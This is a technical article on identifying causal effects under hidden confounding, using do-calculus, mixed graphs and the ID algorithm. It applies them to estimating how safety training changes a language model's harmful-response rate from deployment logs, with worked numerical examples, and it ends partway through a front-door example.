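# Identifying causal effects under hidden confounding, and estimating the effect of safety training from deployment logs

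## Background: causal effects, hidden confounders and mixed graphs

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies how an outcome would change if someone changed one of its causes. Randomised experiments measure this most directly, because chance decides who receives the treatment. But most available data record what happened when patients, farmers or customers made their own choices, and the people who received a treatment often differ from the rest in ways that nobody recorded. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed a theory, based on diagrams of causes, for determining whether such data are enough to compute an effect.

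The deployment log of a language model is a record of this kind. A company trains its model to refuse harmful requests, puts the new version into service and wants to learn from ordinary traffic what the training did to the model's behaviour. Five variables describe the situation:

- T, the model version, is the treatment: 0 for the version before the safety training, 1 for the version after it.
- X, the context, is everything the model was given when it answered: the prompt, earlier turns, system prompt, memory and tool results.
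- M, the response, is the model's output, or a label that a grader gives it, such as harmful or refused.
- Y, the downstream outcome, is what happens afterwards, such as the user's rating, next act or harm suffered.
- U, the hidden user state, covers unrecorded facts about the user, such as intent or skill.

A good log records the first four. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) use almost the same set in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* to compare language models from usage data, and write A for the model.

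### Seeing and intervening

The new version's harmful-response rate in the log is a conditional probability, P(M = harmful | T = 1). It is the share of harmful responses among the conversations that the new version answered. The company needs to know what that share would be if everyone got the new version, which is written P(M = harmful | do(T = 1)). In general, P(y | do(t)) is the probability of y when an intervention sets T to t, whereas P(y | t) is the probability of y among cases where T was observed to equal t.

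Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, use aspirin to illustrate the difference between observing an action and intervening. P(headache | aspirin) is the chance of a headache among people who took aspirin for their usual reasons, such as family advice, time pressure and taste. P(headache | do(aspirin)) is the chance of a headache after a new decision to take aspirin, regardless of those reasons.

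The formal definition comes from *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995), which uses "set" where later papers use "do". Each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance. For example, one function might determine T from U, as when users pick their version, and another might determine M from T and X. An intervention replaces the function for T with a chosen value and leaves every other function unchanged. The causal effect is the distribution that the altered system generates. This definition assumes that the other mechanisms stay the same, so that a model version answers a given context the same way whether the user chose that version or the company imposed it.

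### Confounding, with a worked example

Suppose the safety training halves the rate of harmful responses for both benign and adversarial users. Suppose also that the new version happens to serve a larger share of adversarial users than the old one did.

| | Old version (T = 0) | New version (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, benign users | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Harmful responses, adversarial users | 10% | 5% |
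| Adversarial share of traffic | 2% | 10% |
| Harmful responses, all traffic | 0.298% | 0.545% |

The last row is a weighted average: 0.98 × 0.10% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.298% for the old version, and 0.90 × 0.05% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.545% for the new version. An analyst who compares these totals finds that the rate of harmful responses rose by more than 80%, even though the training run halved the risk for every user. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

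Two formulas locate the error. Seeing and intervening both average over the user types u, but with different weights:

P(m | t) = Σᵤ P(m | t, u) P(u | t)

P(m | do(t)) = Σᵤ P(m | t, u) P(u)

The first uses the mix of users that each version actually had, and the second uses the same mix for both versions. If each version answered half of the logged conversations, adversarial users make up 6% of the total. Then P(harmful | do(T = 0)) is 0.694% and P(harmful | do(T = 1)) is 0.347%. These probabilities depend on the population used for averaging, but here their ratio is always one half because the training halves the rate in both groups.

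Shifts in the mix of users are common. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) starts from the observation that the way people use language models changes over time and differs between places and user groups. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), which compares model versions by how much people go on to use them, notes that unobserved user traits may drive both the tasks people bring and their later engagement. In a benign example from Jin and Syrgkanis, a reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for concision and also rate its summaries higher.

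How to treat the shift in the user mix depends on its cause. If a free-trial campaign put its recruits on the new version and also drew a different sort of user, the campaign affected both the version and the user mix, and the raw comparison is misleading. If the new version itself attracted people who wanted to break it, the extra adversaries would be an effect of the release, and a company might well want to count them. The example assumes that a campaign caused the shift.

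The first situation, in which treatment and outcome share a cause, is called confounding. A larger log does not remove the bias it creates. In Pearl's opening example, farmers decide which plots to fumigate based on last year's eelworm population, which the investigator does not know. Pearl notes that the resulting bias interferes "regardless of sample size".

Defining a single confounder is harder than defining confounding. Traditionally, a confounder is a variable, fixed before the treatment, that correlates with both the treatment and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) reject this definition in *On the definition of a confounder* because adjusting for such a variable can create bias where there was none. Suppose we record whether each customer complained last year. Customers on a certain contract are more likely to complain and also get the new version first. Irritable customers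 are also more likely to complain, and they give lower ratings. Past complaints then correlate with both version and rating, even though contract and temper are unrelated and the unadjusted comparison between versions is unbiased. But among customers who complained, those without the contract are more likely to be irritable, so comparing versions within that group creates a spurious difference in ratings.

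VanderWeele and Shpitser therefore begin with sets of variables. A set is sufficient if, among people with the same values of its variables, the treatment is independent of how each person would respond to either treatment. They define a confounder as a pre-treatment variable that belongs to some sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped without losing sufficiency. In the worked example, user type alone is such a set, but user type is not in the log.

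### Causal graphs

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It is acyclic, meaning no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. An arrow allows for a direct effect but does not require one, so the substantive assumptions are in the missing arrows.

In such a graph the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes. With arrows from U to T, X and Y, from T and X to M, and from X and M to Y, it reads

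p(u, t, x, m, y) = p(u) p(t | u) p(x | u) p(m | t, x) p(y | x, m, u).

An intervention on T removes the arrows into T and drops the factor p(t | u), leaving the other factors unchanged. If the data covered every variable in the graph, one could estimate the remaining factors and multiply them. *Identification in Causal Models With Hidden Variables* (Shpitser, 2020) explains that the effect of any intervention can then be computed from the data. For the effect of T, it is enough to record all the direct causes Z of the treatment along with the treatment and outcome, and use the adjustment formula P(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | t, z) P(z). The interventional average in the worked example has this form with U as Z, but the analyst cannot use it because the log does not record U.

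### From hidden variables to a mixed graph

Keeping U in the graph and treating it as missing data has drawbacks. Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017) point out in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* that infinitely many graphs with hidden variables can imply the same independences in the recorded data, and that assumptions about the values a hidden variable can take may profoundly affect the model. Nobody knows how many unrecorded traits of users matter, or on what scale to measure them.

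The usual remedy is to draw only the recorded variables, with two kinds of edge. An arrow v → w means that v causally influences w, and a two-headed arrow v ↔ w means that v and w share a hidden common cause. If the graph has no directed cycles, it is an acyclic directed mixed graph, or mixed graph for short. Both kinds of edge can connect the same two variables.

Latent projection turns a graph with hidden variables into a mixed graph. For observed variables v and w, the mixed graph contains v → w if a chain of arrows runs from v to w with only hidden variables in between. It contains v ↔ w if a path joins v and w through hidden variables only, with arrowheads pointing into both v and w and no variable along the path where two arrowheads meet.

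As an example, we can add another hidden variable, R, to the graph above to represent how carefully the user read the response. The arrow M → Y then becomes M → R → Y. The log records T, X, M and Y.

| Step | Route in the full graph | Edge in the mixed graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy arrows between recorded variables | T → M, X → M, X → Y | T → M, X → M, X → Y |
| 2. Shorten chains through hidden variables | M → R → Y | M → Y |
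| 3. Replace hidden common causes | T ← U → X | T ↔ X |
| | T ← U → Y | T ↔ Y |
| | X ← U → Y | X ↔ Y |
| 4. Delete U and R | | |

The mixed graph has four arrows and three two-headed arrows. Removing R contributed only one arrow, which the graph needed anyway. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* that a variable that is only an indirect cause in the full graph can become a direct cause in the projected one, so "direct" here means direct relative to the variables in the log.

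No two-headed arrow touches M because the full graph has no arrow from U to M. Jin and Syrgkanis make the same assumption and consider it natural for a model that answers a single request from its input and its own randomness. They restrict it to that setting because, over several adaptive rounds, the user's hidden state can keep affecting the output in ways the recorded context does not capture.

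If the company deletes the prompts from the log for privacy, X also becomes a hidden variable. The path T ← U → X → M then adds the edge T ↔ M alongside the arrow T → M, even though the users and models have not changed. The new edge means that version and response share a hidden common cause, as in the worked example, where the analyst has only the version and a harmfulness label.

The detail that projection discards is not needed to determine whether an effect can be computed. Wu and Robeva (2026) state in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* that an effect is identifiable in the full graph exactly when it is identifiable in the projection, and by the same formula. One mixed graph can therefore represent a class of full graphs. For example, if the free-trial campaign influenced both T and U, and U had no arrow to T, the projection onto T, X, M and Y would have the same edges,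 so the analyst need not decide between the two accounts.

### What "identified" means

The observed marginal is the joint distribution of the recorded variables, obtained by summing the hidden variables out of the full distribution. An effect P(y | do(t)) is identified for a given mixed graph if any two causal models with that graph and the same observed marginal agree on its value. Equivalently, a single formula computes the effect from the observed marginal in every model with that graph.

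Under the definition, the analyst knows the observed marginal exactly, with no sampling error. Pearl notes that two models with the same observed marginal but different effects are enough to prove that an effect is not identified. The log with only T and M is consistent with at least three such models, again with half of the traffic on each version.

| Old version / new version | Training halves the risk | Training does nothing | Training raises the risk |
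|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial share of traffic | 2% / 10% | 2% / 4.495% | 2% / 10% |
| Harmful rate, benign users | 0.10% / 0.05% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.298% / 0.545% |
| Harmful rate, adversarial users | 10% / 5% | 10% / 10% | 0.298% / 0.545% |
| Logged harmful rate | 0.298% / 0.545% | 0.298% / 0.545% | 0.298% / 0.545% |
| Harmful rate under do(T) | 0.694% / 0.347% | 0.42% / 0.42% | 0.298% / 0.545% |

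All three columns fit the graph with T → M and T ↔ M. With ten times as many conversations, the analyst could estimate the two logged rates more precisely but still couldn't tell which column is correct. That would require either another recorded variable or a defensible reason to remove an edge from the graph. Without either, the log may still confine the effect to a range, known as bounds.

Whether a causal effect is identifiable depends on the graph and on which variables are recorded. For small graphs, one can often tell by inspection. Larger graphs need an algorithm, which splits the graph into districts, groups of variables connected by two-headed arrows. The algorithm fails exactly when it encounters a structure called a hedge.

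These definitions also assume overlap, also called positivity, which means that the combinations of values a formula uses occur in the data. For the adjustment formula, every kind of user or context being averaged over must have some chance of being paired with each model version.

Pearl's definition requires a strong form of overlap, in which every combination of recorded values has a positive probability. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) shows that most effects would not be identifiable without some such condition, but that the weaker condition just described is enough for adjustment. If a company switches all its traffic to the new version overnight and the analyst wants to adjust for the date, even the weaker condition fails, because no day has conversations with both versions.

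## Stating the effect and drawing the graph of a deployment log

The worked example specified the treatment, the outcome and the population of users. An analyst with a real log has to choose all three before running any algorithm, and a careless choice produces a correct answer about a different effect from the one the analyst wanted to know.

### What counts as the treatment

People who ask what "the safety training" did may mean one trained checkpoint (a fixed set of weights), the training recipe that produced it, or the whole served system with its prompts and filters.

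Researchers usually care about the recipe, because they want to know whether to use the method again. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) define its effect in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. For a training recipe ψ and a change a to that recipe, the effect is

τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where y(a) is the outcome for a model trained with the change, such as its rate of harmful responses, and y(∅) is the outcome for a model trained without it. The expectation averages over random variation between training runs. The ideal experiment would therefore train many models with the change and many without it, then compare the averages. Nobody can afford this at the scale of frontier models, and the paper examines the assumptions behind the cheaper substitutes.

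A log that compares two checkpoints has one training run per arm. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) write in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, "A checkpoint is one sample from a recipe." Their definition of a recipe excludes the random draw, whereas König and colleagues include random seeds. The narrower definition suits the question here better because a company that repeats its safety training on next year's model will get a new draw.

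Suppose the harmful-response rate varies between training runs with variance σ² around the recipe's average. The difference between one old and one new checkpoint then equals the effect of the recipe plus a random error with variance 2σ². A billion logged conversations would give a precise estimate of the difference between the two checkpoints but would not reduce this error. If the company applied the safety training to the old checkpoint itself and wants to know only what such training does from that starting point, the old checkpoint's rate is fixed and the error variance is σ².

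The variation can be large. In an extreme case from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same ordinary fine-tuning of a small Llama model could give a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied safety training in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They compared 150 small models and attributed about 19% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked to the post-training seed (interval 11% to 37%). Both results come from models with about a billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about σ for a commercial model.

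Published documentation seldom shows how much results vary between training runs. Choi and colleagues surveyed the model cards of 300 fine-tuned language models and found three that reported results from more than one run. In their own experiments, one recipe for a hallucination detector reached an accuracy of about 0.97 in most runs, but about one run in five missed the required level and several were close to chance. A company that deployed one of the failures would learn a lot about that checkpoint but could badly misjudge the recipe.

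Releases also combine several changes. König and colleagues give the example of calendar time. Newer model families have newer architectures, but their training data also resemble the benchmarks more closely, so a raw comparison attributes gains to the architecture that may come from the data. A new version that combines safety training with fresh pretraining data poses the same difficulty, because every conversation with the safety training also has the fresh data. T can then only stand for the release as a whole. To attribute the effect to the safety training, the company needs two checkpoints that differ only in that training.

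Users, however, interact with a checkpoint only as part of a larger system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that can happen after release into layers. At the model layer, a provider may retrain the weights or quantize them (store them at lower numerical precision). The system layer includes system prompts, safety classifiers, retrieval, tool access, routing and the amount of computation per answer. At the surface layer, a chatbot and an API may behave differently under the same model name.

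A model's safeguards can change substantially while its name stays the same. Anthropic's Fable 5 runs behind classifiers that send some requests to a less capable model. Anthropic changed the biology classifier in August 2026, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced such handovers by about 85% in testing. An analyst who codes all Fable 5 traffic from before and after the update as T = 1 would average over two different systems.

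Outsiders often cannot tell which system they are looking at. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at ICML 2026, reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers, seven of them model developers and six hosting companies. None documented the served version well enough for a reader to connect it to a published safety evaluation. A complete link would require a version number for the evaluated model, a user-visible identifier for the served version, and an account of which changes trigger a new evaluation. The audit also tested live systems and found that behaviour varied between hosts of the same DeepSeek model, between languages, and over time. Without that link, outsiders cannot tell which part of the system caused the variation.

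Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result with a partly different sample of nine developers and seven hosts. All nine developers offered versioned identifiers, and seven of them published quantitative safety results, but none let an outsider trace a response to an evaluation of the version that produced it. DeepSeek's identifier "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

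Both studies looked at public information, so they do not show that the companies lack the records. A company's own analyst may be able to reconstruct the version of every component from internal registries. Someone who works from conversations that users have shared, labelled only with a model name, usually cannot. Versions matter because of a condition that König and colleagues call consistency, which requires that the outcome observed under a treatment equal the outcome that would follow from imposing it. If "T = 0" covers ten different systems, there is no single treatment to impose. The remedy is to define T as a pair of complete configurations, each specifying the weights, system prompt, filters and routing rules, and to drop or separately label traffic that ran on anything else.

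### Which outcome, and in which contexts

With the treatment settled, the analyst can still ask for several different effects.

| Effect | Contexts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| In one context | One prompt with its history | Change in the chance of, say, a harmful response to that input |
| Direct | A fixed collection, the same for both versions | Average change in responses to the same inputs |
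| Total, on responses | Whatever users send to each version | Change in the harmful-response rate in live traffic |
| Total, on downstream outcomes | Whatever users send to each version | Change in ratings, later behaviour or harm |

The direct effect averages the one-context effects over a distribution P*(x) that the analyst chooses, such as last month's traffic:

Σₓ [P(m | do(T = 1, X = x)) − P(m | do(T = 0, X = x))] P*(x).

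Replay (running both versions on logged contexts) is meant to estimate this quantity. The total effect, P(m | do(T = 1)) − P(m | do(T = 0)), also includes the effect of changes in the contexts, because people adjust what they write to the model they are using.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much this adjustment can matter. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image by writing at least ten prompts, and randomly assigned each person an image model. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people with the older DALL-E 2. Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 produced only about half of this improvement, and the other half came from people writing different prompts for the better model. A third group used DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which a language model rewrote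 each prompt. That step removed 58% of the gain, so the full system improved results much less than DALL-E 3 did without the rewriting.

In that experiment, adaptation added to the benefit of the new model. With safety training, adaptation may reduce the benefit, since a user whose request is refused can rephrase it. In this invented example, the shares of traffic are those that would result if everyone used the old version or if everyone used the new one.

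| Type of context | Share, old version | Share, new version | Harmful rate, old version | Harmful rate, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Openly harmful request | 2.5% | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Disguised harmful request | 0.5% | 2% | 30% | 24% |

The old version gives harmful responses to 0.65% of its traffic (2.5% × 20% + 0.5% × 30%). On the same contexts, the new version would give 0.22%, so the direct effect is a fall of 0.43 percentage points. But users switch to disguised requests, where the new version is only slightly better, so its live rate is 0.52% and the total effect is a fall of 0.13 points. If disguised requests rose to 3% of traffic, harmful responses to them alone would make up 0.72% of traffic, and the total effect would be an increase even though the new version is safer in every type of context.

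The direct effect also depends on whose contexts the analyst holds fixed. On the traffic the new version attracts, the old version would have a harmful rate of 0.80%, and the direct effect would be a fall of 0.28 percentage points instead of 0.43. Analysts who report a direct effect should therefore state when and from whom they collected the contexts. Neither the direct nor the total effect is more correct, but a developer who wants to know whether the training changed the model's behaviour needs the direct effect, and a regulator who wants to know whether the public is safer needs the total effect.

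In long conversations, the contexts shift even if users never learn anything about the model, because the context of the fifth response, for example, contains the first four, which the same version wrote. An analyst who holds that context fixed removes any effect the version had through its earlier answers. The opening message of a conversation does not have this problem, although users may still bring habits from previous conversations, or a jailbreak that someone else found and posted online. Sharing jailbreaks violates the no-interference condition, which König and colleagues also list, because one user's outcome then depends on which version other users had.

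In the graph that Jin and Syrgkanis use, the choice of model affects the downstream outcome only through the response. That is doubtful when users can see which model answered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a handover the user sees a notice and a label naming the substitute model. A user annoyed by the notice may give a low rating to a good answer. If so, the graph needs an arrow T → Y.

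### Drawing the graph

The missing arrow from U to M is the most useful assumption available for a deployment log. It means that the context screens off the user:

P(m | t, x, u) = P(m | t, x).

A malicious user and a novelist who send the same text to the same system have the same probability of getting each answer, so the graph has no direct arrow from the user's intent to the answer. This follows from how a language model computes its answer, whereas in most applications of causal inference an analyst has to use subject knowledge to justify leaving out an arrow.

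The argument applies to the model's full input, but the log may record only part of it. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore require X to include every input that affects the model's behaviour in deployment. The next table lists common gaps in the log and the two-headed arrows they add to the graph. Without such gaps, the graph has no two-headed arrows at M.

| Missing from the log | How it connects | Edges it can add |
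|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier chats | The user's traits shape the memory, which shapes the response | T ↔ M, X ↔ M, M ↔ Y |
| System prompt that changed around the release date | The date determines both the version and the prompt | T ↔ M |
| Results of searches and other tools | The date determines both the version and what the search finds | T ↔ M |
| Text lost to truncation or redaction | The user's traits shape the lost text, which shapes the response | T ↔ M, X ↔ M, M ↔ Y |
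| Account data that a router uses | The user's traits decide which model or filter handles the request | T ↔ M, X ↔ M, M ↔ Y |

A missing input does no such damage if it varies independently of users, versions and outcomes. For example, the log doesn't need to record the random numbers that the model uses to pick its words, since they only add noise. A hidden system prompt that the company introduced as part of the new version is also harmless if the analyst has defined the treatment as the whole served system, because the prompt then lies on the path from T to M and is part of the effect.

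An outsider may not be able to tell whether a hidden input exists. *The name is not the model*, a LessWrong post, describes a model served through two routes. On one route, about one in ten refusals cited a numbered rule that was not in the logged system prompt, and on the other route none did. The model may have invented the rule, or a serving layer may have inserted it.

Routing can also change what T means. Anthropic's page describes classifiers that check every request to Fable 5 and its successor 5.1, including memory, search results and files as well as the latest message. When they flag a request, an Opus model answers it and stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a different arrangement, in which a router sends sensitive parts of conversations to particular models. The head of ChatGPT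 said in September 2025 that such routing happened message by message and that the switch was temporary (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

An analyst who groups responses by the model that wrote them will find few of the riskiest requests under Fable 5, because the classifiers have already moved them elsewhere. Its harmful-response rate would look low even if the model itself were no safer than its predecessor. Several outside organisations had the same problem, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai. They could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, and on one benchmark the fallback rate was 100%.

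There are two consistent ways to draw this routing. If T is the model that answered, the graph needs an arrow X → T, because the context affects which model answers. If T is the model the user selected, the router is part of the served system, and a handover to Opus is one way that system responds. The analyst can choose between the two only if the log records which model answered each message.

If users adapt to the version they have, the analyst needs an arrow T → X. Together with an arrow X → T, it forms a cycle, which a mixed graph may not contain. Giving each turn its own variables removes the cycle, because no arrow then points backward in time. In a two-turn conversation, X₁ affects T₁, both affect M₁, and M₁ becomes part of X₂, which then affects T₂ and M₂. If the model stays selected after a switch, there is also an arrow T₁ → T₂.

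In a conversation with several turns, the screening-off assumption can hold for each response separately, given the full context at that moment. It fails if the analyst takes only the opening prompt as X and asks whether any response in the conversation was harmful, because X then omits the later turns in which a determined user keeps pushing. Grading preserves the assumption if the grader reads only the context and the response, but can undermine it if the grader also looks up the user's history before deciding whether an answer was harmful, because U can then affect M through the grade.

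### Who is missing from the log

A log available for analysis may exclude people who opted out of data use, customers with enterprise contracts, and chats that users deleted. We can write S = 1 for a conversation that remains in the log and add S to the graph. The analyst sees only the distribution of T, X, M and Y given S = 1.

Exclusion creates two problems. The people in the log may differ from everyone else, so an effect measured among them may not hold for enterprise customers. Exclusion can also create an association between variables that have no causal connection, which König and colleagues call selection bias. Suppose users are randomly assigned to the new version, but it comes with a stricter data policy and privacy-minded users opt out in response. Both the version and the user's traits now affect S, so among the conversations that remain, the new version has fewer privacy-minded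 users despite the random assignment. Similarly, deeplearning.ai reports that some evaluators of Fable 5 withheld their proprietary prompts because of Anthropic's new data-retention policy.

Opt-outs of this kind bias a comparison of ratings, since privacy-minded users may rate differently. They bias a comparison of responses less. If the response doesn't depend on the user once the context is known, and if S depends only on the user, the context and the version, then P(m | t, x, S = 1) = P(m | t, x). The analyst can then estimate the effect correctly in each logged context, but not in contexts that never appear in the log, such as a bank's internal documents.

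Deletion is more troublesome because it happens after the user has read the response. Suppose each version receives 100 requests for the same harmful instructions. The old version complies with 80 and the new version with 20. Half of the users who get a refusal delete the chat as useless, and nobody else deletes anything. For the old version, the log then contains 80 harmful responses and 10 refusals, a harmful rate of 89% instead of the true 80%. For the new version, it contains 20 harmful responses and 40 refusals, a rate of 33% instead of 20%. If every refused user deleted the chat, both logged rates would be 100% and the log would show no effect of the training. Randomising the versions or recording the context perfectly would not remove this bias.

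*Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (Chen and Mooij, 2026) gives a more general way to handle selection. It starts from a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the causal graphs that imply the same pattern of independences in the data. Software can learn such a graph from the data under standard assumptions, so an analyst who cannot justify one particular causal graph may still be able to proceed. Earlier identification methods for partial ancestral graphs assumed no selection. Chen and Mooij's algorithm takes the learned graph and either returns a formula that is valid for every causal graph it represents or reports failure. The algorithm is complete, meaning that it fails only when the effect is not identifiable in at least one of those causal graphs.

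For a deployment log, this lets an analyst ask whether an effect is identifiable without first assuming that deletions and opt-outs are harmless. If the effect is not identifiable across the whole class of graphs, it may still be identifiable once the analyst rules some of them out, for example because they know that the user affects the response only through the context.

This effect, however, is P(m | do(t), S = 1), the distribution of responses among conversations that would still be in the log after the intervention. In the deletion example, it is 89% for the old version and 33% for the new one, the same misleading figures as before. To recover 80% and 20%, the company needs information from outside the log, such as a count of deleted chats by version and type of response.

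## Deciding whether an effect is identified: the algorithm step by step

An analyst who has chosen an effect and drawn a mixed graph can determine mechanically whether the recorded variables are enough to compute that effect. The method grew out of Pearl's 1995 do-calculus, which has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·). The first adds or drops an observation, the second exchanges an observation for an intervention, and the third adds or drops an intervention, each under a condition on the graph. There is no set order for applying the rules, and Tikka and Karvanen (2017), in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect*, need six applications to derive one effect in a graph with four variables. Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, gave an exact test for the effect of one variable on all the others. Their work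 on districts led to the ID algorithm, a general procedure that Shpitser and Pearl published in 2006 with a proof that it finds every identifiable effect. In the same year Huang and Valtorta proved that the do-calculus can also derive every such effect, in a paper since reposted as *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012). Richardson and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the algorithm around a single operation called fixing, and Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, gives a short account of this version.

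### Splitting the effect into district terms

The algorithm takes a mixed graph and an effect such as P(y | do(t)) and works in four steps:

1. Keep the outcome Y and every variable with a directed path to Y that does not run through T.
2. Split the kept variables into districts, using only the two-headed arrows between them.
3. Write the effect as a sum of products, with one term for each district.
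4. Try to compute each term from the recorded distribution. If any term fails, report that the effect is not identified.

In symbols, step 3 reads

P(y | do(t)) = Σ Π_D P(d | do(pa(D))).

The product runs over the districts D, and pa(D) stands for the direct causes of D's members that lie outside D. If T is one of these direct causes, it takes the value t. The sum runs over the values of every kept variable except Y.

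Step 1 discards variables that cannot affect the outcome once an intervention sets T. These are the variables that affect the outcome only through T and the variables with no path to the outcome.

Step 3 generalises the factorisation used for graphs without hidden variables. In those graphs, every district contains a single variable, and its term is the probability of that variable given its direct causes. When hidden common causes link several variables, their probabilities do not separate in this way, so the formula keeps them in one term. The term for a district D is the distribution its variables would have if an intervention set all the other variables.

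### Fixing variables one at a time

To compute the term for a district D, the algorithm starts from the joint distribution of all recorded variables. It then turns the variables outside D into constants one at a time, a step called fixing.

The algorithm may fix a variable R only if no other variable is both a descendant of R and a member of R's district. A descendant of R is any variable that can be reached from R by following the arrows. In *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*, Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020) express the condition as a requirement that no sequence of variables, each sharing an unmeasured confounder with the next, connects R to anything that R affects.

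To fix R, the algorithm deletes every edge in the graph with an arrowhead at R, including two-headed arrows, and keeps the arrows out of R. It also divides the distribution by the conditional probability of R given the variables that are not its descendants.

The chain rule of probability explains the division. Let q be the current distribution, n the values of R's non-descendants and e the values of its descendants. Then

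q(n, r, e) = q(n) q(r | n) q(e | r, n).

An intervention on R does not change the distribution of its non-descendants, so q(n) stays. Under the condition for fixing, observing R = r and setting R = r give the same distribution for the descendants given n, so q(e | r, n) stays too. Only the middle factor, q(r | n), describes how R came to have its value, and the division removes it. The algorithm relies on overlap here to ensure that the divisor is not zero.

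Richardson and colleagues show that it is enough to condition the divisor on the other members of R's district and the direct causes of that district, instead of on all the non-descendants. If no two-headed arrow touches R, the divisor is the probability of R given its direct causes, and fixing R drops one factor from the product, as in a graph without hidden variables. If R has no children, fixing R is the same as summing it out.

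The earlier example of past complaints shows why the order of fixing can matter. The mixed graph has the edges T → Y, T ↔ C (through the customer's contract) and C ↔ Y (through the customer's temper), where C is past complaints. To find the effect of the version on the rating, the algorithm keeps only Y, so it must fix T and C.

The algorithm cannot fix T first, because Y is a descendant of T and the chain T ↔ C ↔ Y puts both in one district. But C has no children, so the algorithm can fix C, which sums C out of the distribution and deletes both two-headed arrows. T is then alone in its district, and fixing it gives P(t, y) / P(t) = P(y | t). The unadjusted comparison between versions is therefore correct, which agrees with the earlier informal argument.

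Richardson and colleagues call a district intrinsic if the algorithm can isolate it in this way. An effect is identified exactly when all the districts from step 2 are intrinsic in the full graph.

The algorithm doesn't need to search over possible orders, because an early choice never blocks a later step. Fixing only deletes edges, and deleting an edge cannot give a variable new descendants or enlarge its district, so a variable that is fixable now will remain fixable. The algorithm can therefore take any fixable variable it finds, and if it finds none, no other order would have succeeded. Ten variables have 3,628,800 orders, but the algorithm needs at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 checks per district, and each check is a simple search of the graph. The total work grows as a polynomial in the number of variables. Richardson and colleagues also prove that all permissible orders lead to the same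 graph and the same distribution.

The 2006 version of the algorithm is a fast recursive procedure of seven lines. *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* (Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer, 2026) shows that for an identifiable effect, the algorithm calls itself at most 3 + k(n + 1) times, where n is the number of variables and k is the number of districts in the split. For the three-variable graph in the next example, the bound is 11 calls and the algorithm makes six.

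### Deriving the front-door formula

Suppose a hidden variable affects both the treatment T and the outcome Y, and T affects Y only through a recorded variable M, which the hidden variable does not affect. The graph is T → M → Y with T ↔ Y.

M and Y are the variables to keep. No two-headed arrow joins them, so each forms its own district, and step 3 gives

P(y | do(t)) = Σₘ P(m | do(t)) P(y | do(m)).

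The algorithm then computes the two terms by fixing.

| Term | Fix | Why the algorithm may fix it | Resulting distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(m \| do(t)) | Y | Y has no children | P(t, m) |
| | T | Fixing Y deleted T ↔ Y, so T is alone in its district | P(t, m) / P(t) = P(m \| t) |
| P(y \| do(m)) | M | M is alone in its district | P(t, m, y) / P(m \| t) = P(t) P(y \| t, m) |
| | T | Fixing M deleted T → M, so T has no children | Σₜ′ P(y \| t′, m) P(t′) |

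Substituting both results gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(t)) = Σₘ P(m | t) Σₜ′ P(y | t′, m) P(t′).

Here t is the value that the intervention sets, and t′ runs over all values of the treatment T. The outer factor measures the effect of T on M, which is unconfounded. The inner sum measures the effect of M on the outcome. It adjusts for T because people with different values of M tend to differ in T, and hence in the hidden variable.

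To check the formula with numbers, suppose a safety update makes a model attach a warning to more of its answers. The old version attaches a warning to a random 25% of answers, and the new version to a random 75%. Half of all users are irritable, and 80% of them pick the new version, compared with 20% of the other users. The probability that a user complains is 10%, plus 30 percentage points if the answer has a warning and 50 points if the user is irritable. The log records the version, the warning and the complaint, but not whether the user is irritable.

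| Complaint rate in the log | No warning | Warning | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 50% | 27.5% |
| New version | 50% | 80% | 72.5% |

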